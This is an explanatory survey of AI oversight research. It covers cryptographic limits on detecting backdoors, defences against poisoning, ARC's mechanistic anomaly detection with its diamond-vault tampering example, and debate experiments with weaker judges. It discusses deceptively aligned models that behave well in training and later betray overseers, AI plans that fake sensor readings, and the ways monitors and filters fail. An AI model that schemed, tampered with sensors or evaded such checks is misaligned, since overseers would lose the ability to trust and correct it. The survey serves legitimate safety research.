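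One assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The other is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its outputs. More exactly, if two programs of equal size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

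The theorem means no single efficient method can protect every circuit, including every neural network large enough to imitate one. It doesn't rule out a method that works on the networks people train.

### The cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

AI systems have started to find new attacks on cryptography, but as of early December 2026 those assumptions still stand, with one open question.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build an obfuscator if four problems are hard enough. One involves bilinear groups, which cryptographers construct from elliptic curves. Another is learning with errors (LWE), which means solving a large system of linear equations when every equation is slightly off. The other two involve a different kind of noisy equation and very simple generators of random-looking bits.

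On 30 November, Anthropic released an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, in theory, these versions no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The obfuscator of Jain, Lin and Sahai uses ordinary LWE, which lacks that structure. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers found no new attack on less structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind LWE, and none for conventional computers. The new attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest encryption standard it applies to.

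One of the four assumptions behind the 2020 construction could fail if recently disclosed discoveries affect the elliptic curves behind bilinear groups, which is an open question. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been at a briefing on the findings, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

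Breaking the bilinear-group assumption would not show that obfuscation is impossible. A large quantum computer would break it anyway, and cryptographers have already proposed obfuscation constructions meant to withstand one. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several, although one relies partly on NTRU, a structured-lattice problem, and the November result is a reason to re-examine it. ARC also suggests that a different cryptographic tool might be enough to prove the circuit theorem. The existence of one-way functions is a much weaker assumption, and breaking RSA or elliptic curves would not rule it out.

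Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of interactive proofs, argues from public evidence that the mathematical foundations of cryptography are not crumbling (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). However, she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Obfuscators of this kind are still too slow for anyone to use. *Obfuscation* (2026), an introduction to the subject, puts the running time above λ^10, where λ is a security setting usually around 100, so the total is more than 10^20 steps. The circuit theorem shows that a general defence can't exist, but nobody could yet plant the backdoor it describes.

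### Models examined without an input, and weak filters

Two results show the limits of other kinds of overseer. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any classifier can contain a backdoor that an overseer with black-box access cannot detect, and some kinds of model can contain one that even an overseer who reads the weights cannot detect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under similar assumptions that, for some models, every filter much weaker than the model fails to recognise the harmful prompts, and that some harmful outputs get past every efficient filter.

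The result about outputs applies only when harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter is trivial to build if an overseer can easily tell from an output whether it is harmful, as the maintainer could with the malicious code change. They also concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that attacks on real systems have often exploited weaknesses that first looked artificial. That is a fair warning against relying only on a filter that uses little compute, but it gives no estimate of how often such a filter fails on ordinary models.

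### Correcting an answer without detecting the trigger

An overseer may not need to know whether an input is a trigger if it can get a reliable answer either way. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, compares this to washing your hands without checking them for germs.

One such method runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and uses the most common answer. If about 97.7% of the copies would receive the same answer, then no change to the input smaller than twice the noise's standard deviation can alter the result. So if the trigger is a small change to an ordinary input, the overseer gets the same answer as for the ordinary input. The method fails if the trigger is a larger change, or if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers for all inputs near this one.

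Another method extends the self-corrector, which recovered the remainder of 100 from a faulty program by running it on random numbers instead. Suppose the right answers follow a polynomial of degree 2 in many variables, in a number system with finitely many values. The overseer draws a random line through the suspect input, runs the model at three other points on the line, and calculates the value at the suspect input from those answers. Each point is random on its own, so if the model errs on at most a ninth of inputs, all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure makes the result more reliable.

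In 2024, Goldwasser and three colleagues extended this approach to functions of real numbers that are close to polynomials. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would allow something similar. Without such structure, a chatbot's answer to one question can't be reconstructed from its answers to other, random questions.

### How far this carries over to trained networks

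The circuit theorem assumes an attacker who can write the function directly. Many real backdoors come from poisoned training data, which gives the attacker much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence the model only through training labels.

Kaneko argues that if training on labelled examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure has learned that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. By the same argument, training can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

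This is good evidence that the worst case doesn't arise from that kind of poisoning. But the defender needs known triggers, for example from past incidents, whereas the defender in the original game has one suspect input and no confirmed triggers. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

Christiano and colleagues were concerned with a different danger, one that involves no outside attacker. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it infers from clues that it is being trained, and behaves badly when those clues are missing. In the analogy, the original function corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, the altered function to the deceptive model, and the trigger to an input that reveals that training is over.

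The analogy favours the defender in one respect. If a model misbehaved once in a million inputs, a training run with a billion examples would include about 1,000 failures, and training would probably remove the behaviour. ARC argues on these lines that misbehaviour which survives training must be rare compared with 1/VC, as long as the training set grows in step with the number of parameters. An unlimited defender wins when misbehaviour is that rare. But with the published constants, the guarantee for a network with a VC dimension of a billion beats guessing only if ε is below one in 30 billion.

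The analogy with deceptive models fails because the attacker's trigger is random. Relearning works because a modest random sample will probably miss the few inputs on which the attacker changed the answer, so a function learned from that sample is unlikely to reproduce the change. A deceptive model's triggers follow from its reasoning about where it is, and a replacement trained on its good behaviour might come to reason the same way, for the same reasons. The two models would then agree on the trigger, and the defender would accept a bad output. ARC concludes that relearning exploits a flaw in the analogy and is unlikely to transfer well. It has similar doubts about other methods that replace the model with a more "normal" one, since training may favour deceptive models.

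Mechanistic defences look more promising because they don't depend on a replacement model behaving well. Some part of the network has to detect that training is over, and a defender might notice that part becoming active, much as it notices a long path in a decision tree. This is harder in a neural network because its computation isn't laid out in a readable path. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as exact as a cryptographic obfuscator, but researchers still struggle to read the networks it produces. Christiano and colleagues offered few examples of mechanistic defences, and none for neural networks.

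Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has a record of how the model was trained. In the proof of the circuit theorem, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC has proposed studying versions of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching the whole training process. Other proposed versions limit the attacker's computing power, or let the attacker choose the trigger as long as it meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

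The game also counts an output as bad only if it differs from the original function's output. Someone might tamper with a model so that it always recommends Bird Labs. On a day when Bird Labs had the best offer, a defender that had relearned the original function perfectly would accept the recommendation, because the untampered model would have made it too.

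## The argument for flagging outputs produced for an unusual reason

An overseer who wants to object to the Bird Labs recommendation even when it happens to be right has to ask what inside the model produced it. In November 2022, ARC published an argument by Paul Christiano, who now heads ARC, that an algorithm could answer this question without anyone having to interpret the network. Christiano developed the argument with his colleague Mark Xu, and they call the method mechanistic anomaly detection.

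### The diamond in the vault

An owner keeps a diamond in a vault with several cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour if the owner follows a given plan, such as locking a door or posting a guard. The owner wants to try many plans in the model and choose one after which the cameras still show the diamond. But some plans let a thief take the diamond and feed the cameras a false picture, so the predicted footage looks the same as it would if the diamond were still there.

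Christiano's argument has five premises:

1. The owner has trusted data, a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. The model predicts these cases well.
2. There is an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why it predicts that the diamond will appear.
3. Somebody, or some algorithm, can find that explanation.
4. On a new input for which the model predicts that the diamond will appear, an algorithm can test whether the explanation still covers the prediction.
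5. If the diamond is gone, the explanation won't cover it.

The predictions follow a very specific pattern, which is a reason to expect an explanation. Millions of pixels together show a diamond, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the stone looks the same from one moment to the next. Training the model to match reality would explain a correct prediction of faked footage equally well, so Christiano wants an explanation that starts from the weights and ignores where they came from. He expects a weaker kind of argument than a proof, one that ARC had not fully defined.

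Christiano supports the last premise with imaginary heists. Normally, the camera keeps showing the diamond because light reflects off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and copied its appearance. The normal explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because they resist small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. Christiano suggests that if a robber did something that left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could reasonably define that as not stealing it.

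In the discussion under ARC's post, Ramana Kumar objected that a model might have an alien notion of what it is for an object to persist, one that could fit every trusted case and also fit a theft. Christiano replied that he could not construct a concrete example and suspected none existed, but that nobody could settle the question until ARC had a precise definition of an explanation.

### Splitting an output between normal and novel reasons

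In the formal version, f(x) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, such as how clearly the predicted footage shows the diamond. E[f] is the average of f over the trusted data. On a new input x*, f deviates from that average by f(x*) − E[f]. The overseer wants to know how much of this deviation comes from normal reasons, those that explain why f varies on the trusted data, and how much comes from novel ones.

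Suppose, to take an invented case, that f is the sum of two signals inside the model. One tracks how secure the lock is and the other tracks tampering with the cameras:

| Case | Lock signal | Tampering signal | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on trusted data | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New input, honest plan | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| New input, tampering plan | 1 | 7 | 8 |

On both new inputs, f is 3 above its average, so an overseer who sees only f can't distinguish the two plans. For the honest plan, the lock signal accounts for the whole deviation. For the tampering plan, the lock signal accounts for −4 and the tampering signal for +7. Real networks don't come with labelled signals, so the method needs an explanation to split the deviation into parts like these.

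Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing inside the model. It could therefore pass a strange input that the model handles in the normal way and flag an ordinary-looking input that the model handles in an unusual way.

A complete explanation may include some bad reasons, because tampering could have a small probability even on carefully chosen data. ARC proposes picking a number ε larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for. An algorithm then looks for a part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data but doesn't account for the new output. If it finds one, it flags the output.

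Suppose a locked door accounts for 60% of the cases in which the model predicts a safe diamond, guards for 39.1%, tampering for 0.5% and a guard dog for 0.4%. With ε at 1%, the algorithm can leave out tampering and still explain 99.5% of the cases, so it flags any prediction that depends on tampering. It can't leave out the guards, because they account for more than 1%. It can leave out the dog, so it also flags harmless plans that rely on the dog. ARC considers false alarms of this kind manageable. The algorithm must leave out whole mechanisms, because the test would be worthless if it could choose individual cases to leave out.

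### Explanations that no person has to read

*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) distinguishes the method from mechanistic interpretability, which aims for an account that people can understand, because here only an algorithm has to use the explanation. The explanation must still show which activations vary together and why that leads to predictions of a stable diamond. It isn't enough to assert that the model is a good predictor.

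Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that if the overseer needs a second AI to judge the first one's reasons, it may need a third to judge the second, and so on. Christiano answered that the overseer would not have to trust a second AI. It would search for an explanation, and then for a part of it that fails on the new input, and a simple program can check the results of both searches. The searches could therefore use an untrusted method, as long as the check was sound. Interactive proofs also pair an untrusted search with a trusted check, but Christiano's proposal depends on a formal definition of a good explanation.

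The argument also depends on being able to tell two mechanisms apart efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses this problem. Christiano's test case is a quick check for prime numbers. To check a number n, one raises another number x to the nth power and sees whether the result and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every x, but so do some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Carmichael numbers pass for a different reason than primes do.

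A small change to the check efficiently separates primes from Carmichael numbers. If no efficient algorithm could separate them, that would be evidence against the whole approach. In 2022 Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that were impossible to tell apart efficiently, but he had no general argument that such cases can't exist. He also noted that if someone obfuscates a program, an efficient way to tell its mechanisms apart may exist but be very hard to find.

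### Safe distillation

It is often unclear what counts as an unusual reason, so ARC's researchers have also worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation. A trusted model, T, gives good answers but takes a very long time, perhaps because it reasons at length about each question. Developers train a second model, U, to give the same answers much faster. They worry that U gives good answers only during training and will act against them later.

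In this setting, an anomaly is precisely a case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The overseer has to detect this in about the time U takes, without running T. This might be possible because U learned to solve the same problems, so it should contain the information needed to predict T's answer.

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and published detailed objections after he left. He agrees that safe distillation removes the philosophical confusion, but he doesn't see how the overseer would use T. The rough plan was to match parts of U with parts of T that play the same role. In his counterexample, T is a chess algorithm that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game, which would take an astronomically long time, and U is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which of U's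 activations would correspond to which part of T's search.

More realistic pairs have the same problem. If T writes a long chain of thought, searches the web and consults people, while U answers in one step, the reason they agree depends partly on what is on the web.

Christiano's answer to a different question about chess, in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), suggests a way to avoid the matching. He says that an explanation good enough to estimate a chess network's chance of winning without playing out games would have to capture how the network's effort leads to wins. If the network stopped trying, the estimate would fall, though the word "trying" would appear nowhere in the algorithm's output. This approach doesn't need a slow model for comparison, but it does need a precisely defined outcome, such as winning.

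### Harmless novelty

A detector that flags unusual reasons may flag good ideas. Matolcsi imagines a case where the trusted data contains no nanobots, but a robber later sends a swarm of them to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, so the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would count this defence as the usual reason and still count tampering as unusual.

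Others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected them only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He also thought the disagreement might be meaningless, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC had itself described the problem in 2022. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, the detector might flag a clever defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC thinks it may be acceptable to flag every new kind of situation and supervise it more closely when the concern is a model turning on its overseers. That limits the damage from false alarms but makes a capable model less useful. The commenter Vaniver pointed out that the most valuable uses are often new, such as curing a cancer that nobody has cured before. Christiano replied that the patient can stay healthy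 for an unusual reason, as long as they appear healthy on camera for the normal one.

To distinguish a clever defence from sensor tampering, ARC proposed using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If nobody tries to steal it, or if the AI stops a thief, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with both, the readings have no such common cause. The algorithm would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading on the new input but not for their agreement. No such explanation exists for a clever defence, because any explanation of both readings has to include the diamond being safe, which also explains why they agree. ARC set the idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

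### Half-finished tampering

A related proposal relies on the fragility of tampering. Suppose the overseer could ask the predictor what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan:

| Plan | Cameras after the whole plan | Cameras after part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and post a guard | Both show the diamond | Both show the diamond, or both show an empty vault |
| Take the diamond and fake both camera feeds | Both show the diamond | One may show the diamond and the other an empty vault |

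The overseer would reject any plan with a part that, carried out on its own, makes the cameras disagree. Half of a tampering plan can do this, whereas half of an honest plan may fail but still leaves the cameras in agreement.

Matolcsi likes the idea but lists several gaps. A plan with 30 actions has over a billion subsets of actions to check, although he thinks a good search could cope with that. A more serious problem is that the AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Removing the hiring from the plan removes all the tampering at once, so the cameras never disagree. As he understands it, ARC hoped to delete pieces of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will alter the second camera". But an explanation of an honest plan also contains facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea what the cameras would show if an algorithm deleted one of those.

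The test can also reject honest plans. If a robber is trying to fake both cameras and the AI defends both, half of the AI's plan on its own leaves one camera unprotected, so the pictures don't match. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

Matolcsi also doubts that the proposal has much to do with explanations. If the plan were in English, an overseer would need no theory to delete sentences from it and rerun the predictor. For plans that people can't read, the overseer could delete parts at random or add noise to the model's activations. He considers such experiments very promising, and they would require much less understanding than ARC's approach does.

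### A model that always acts for the same reason

Matolcsi has a more basic objection to using the method against scheming. In a sense, a schemer (a deceptively aligned model) does everything for one reason, to gain power in the long run. That is why it behaves well in training and why it later turns on its developers. If the overseer defines "the usual reason" broadly enough to avoid false alarms, the definition may also cover the betrayal.

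Christiano answered a similar objection from Vikrant Varma in the 2022 discussion under ARC's post. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers, and always tells the truth on the trusted data. An algorithm can replace that decision in the explanation with the fixed answer "tell the truth". The altered explanation still accounts for the model's behaviour on the trusted data, but not for a lie on a new input, so the algorithm flags the lie.

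This reply works well when the model makes the same choice throughout the trusted data. But Matolcsi suspects that a schemer might already be taking small, hidden steps against its developers in that data. If those steps make up more than a share ε of the behaviour, the algorithm can't hold the choice fixed without leaving too much unexplained. The same procedure would also flag a model that never needed to call the police in the trusted data and now decides to. So the reply shows how to make the detector sensitive enough to catch a schemer, but the detector would also raise more alarms about harmless new behaviour.

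### ARC's programme in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. According to the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), released in November, he has also joined OpenAI's board and thinks no single current approach is more than 50% likely to let people control a superintelligence.

*Returning to ARC* presents ARC's work as a backup plan. Christiano sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. ARC wants to find explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then train the network on those predictions. The plan relies on two assumptions. Christiano thinks the first, that every computation has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than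 finding the network was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

He overstates the limits of current experiments when he writes that nobody can yet tell from a model's activations that something has gone wrong. Probes have caught sabotage that text monitors missed, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports detectors that work well on some tasks, though not on all. But nobody has a method that we have reason to expect will work on new kinds of failure.

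Anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's plan. In June 2026 ARC researcher Michael Winer listed it as an optional part, mostly set aside for now. He wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. ARC is working mainly on estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using the matching sampling principle.

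Such an estimator could still judge single outputs. An overseer could ask it to estimate the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated what the model was doing now. Christiano expects this estimate to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. It would miss a takeover that an investigation wouldn't uncover. To catch that, the question would have to refer to what causes people's observations, not just the observations themselves, which is the diamond problem again. Christiano has ideas about it but calls them "far from a complete story".

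### Criticism and replies

Matolcsi's greatest worry about the programme is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of what happened in the world, so an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But an explanation that can do this might also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, and then it would never uncover deception. He also worried that an algorithm rewarded for good explanations might waste effort rediscovering Newton's theory, since a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both.

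Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data, never about the computation. For example, an algorithm should be able to work out from the network and the rules of chess how much losing a queen hurts a chess network's chances. The algorithm should also prefer simple facts about the data. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. He thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve explaining, because it now wants a single explanation of all the structure the network has learned. This plan is clearer but more ambitious than the one Matolcsi criticised, and ARC hasn't tested the part about real data.

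ARC's case for sampling real inputs has a further weakness. It assumes that nothing has optimised those inputs to fool an overseer, but models now write much of what other models read, so some of the inputs come from trained models.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment depends on what people wanted, what they had permitted and what happened as a result, and isn't a property of a network's computation. On this view, no explanation of the weights shows which of those things matter. Christiano, answering a related question, said that ARC is starting with behaviour that has an exact definition and will take on the rest later. So the criticism still applies to goals such as "serve the user well", but is weaker against narrower ones, such as never acting without permission.

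Another commenter, responding to an earlier overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, objected that ARC draws ambitious conclusions from one quite specific approach to interpretability. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, makes a more modest case for the work. He agrees with Matolcsi that the goal is daunting, and counts false alarms in anomaly detection among the objections that worry him most. But he thinks a formal theory of explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would be useful even if the larger plan changed.

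### How much of the model the plan now has to explain

The 2022 argument required explaining only one behaviour, the model's prediction that the diamond will appear. ARC still conceded that its plan "effectively requires interpretability progress", because finding the relevant structure in a network is hard whether or not a person reads the result.

ARC's plan now requires an algorithmic explanation of the whole network, though it still doesn't require humans to understand the model. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the aim as an "exhaustive fine-grained understanding". For a network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters of its own. ARC would be prepared to give up on the method if the compute needed to find the explanation grew faster than the compute needed for training.

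The approach also requires access to the training process, because ARC wants to get around obfuscated weights by recording structure as training adds it. An outside overseer who received only the finished weights or the outputs could not record this structure.

ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Christiano says it would be a huge milestone to explain the networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small ones.

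## Experiments in which weaker judges review single answers

The theorems on debate take human judgments as the standard of correctness, so an overseer can't use them to work out how often real judges are wrong. Experiments can measure this, and most of them share a design. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know, and a judge who would struggle to answer them alone for lack of information or ability. Stronger models, or people standing in for them, then argue about an answer. The judge accepts or rejects it, or picks one of two answers, and the researchers compare the verdicts with the known answers.

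In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and the judge can usually question the model. In debate, two models take opposing sides. In early studies, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right half the time.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

William Saunders and others at the research organisation Ought (2020) broke short arguments about film reviews into steps. Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument, a method called factored evaluation. Participants who saw only the claims did no better than chance at telling true ones from false ones. Those who judged the steps did better, because they could spot implausible steps in arguments for false claims. But Zhang and colleagues report that judgments of individual steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable.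 This is a concern for debate protocols whose outcome depends on a person's judgment of one disputed step.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did much better than either the assistant alone or they themselves did without it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, mostly people from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of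 the time.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed a chance to use important evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with 78% accuracy against 80%. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

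A few months later, stronger models and better prompting brought the advantage back. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions and again hid the story from the judge:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more, but it lowered the judge's accuracy in consultancies. Human judges' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. When the researchers excluded verdicts that people gave with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and people got 94% of those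 right.

The judges in these studies were at a disadvantage because they didn't have the text, but the debaters could supply parts of it by quoting. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. More quotations may not help an overseer who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

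Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned which answer to argue for. But on tasks where the judge could see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

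Assigning the consultant a side at random also makes consultancy easier for debate to beat, since ordinary assistants don't defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage by having one model write a solution and argue for it. In the debate version, a critic then agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples.

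Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight however many there are of each. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judges who checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
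| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt halved the first gain. The gains came mainly from catching errors. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

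In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection. For example, a critic might offer an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

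Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so an overseer could get most of it from a single critique. In the pairs that benefited, later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

### As the gap between judge and model grows

A judge can be far worse than the model at solving a problem and still gain from debate. Debate helped when Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles alone, judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. It didn't help with the two gpt-oss models, which were only 9 percentage points apart. In these experiments, the critic's advantage at checking solutions was a better predictor of whether debate helped than the debater's advantage at finding them.

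Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight declines with the gap. They measured general ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. Models played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and the results gave a curve for each side's skill. From these curves Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if each overseer in a chain supervised a slightly stronger model, which then became the next overseer:

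| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated escape | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. Debate had the best results because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the coding game, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, although the working ones were no harder to spot. These estimates are projections from fitted curves for models available in early 2025, and even the best would leave an overseer wrong about half the time.

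Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two stronger groups. Perhaps stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself.

### People judging recent models

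A model can exploit people's existing beliefs about a question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group had more room to improve because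 it started ten points lower, and it finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added no significant improvement.

Replacing people with AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

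### A weaker model questions a stronger one

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the error bounds for human verifiers, also ran simulations in which a weaker model replaced the human as verifier. A stronger model, the prover, answered a question and listed claims supporting its answer. The verifier could challenge the weakest point, accept the answer or reject it. Zhang and colleagues then looked at answers that the verifier accepted and the prover had never changed. The verifier didn't follow the checks that the theorems prescribe, so the theorems' guarantees don't apply to these simulations.

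The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder test:

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
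| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

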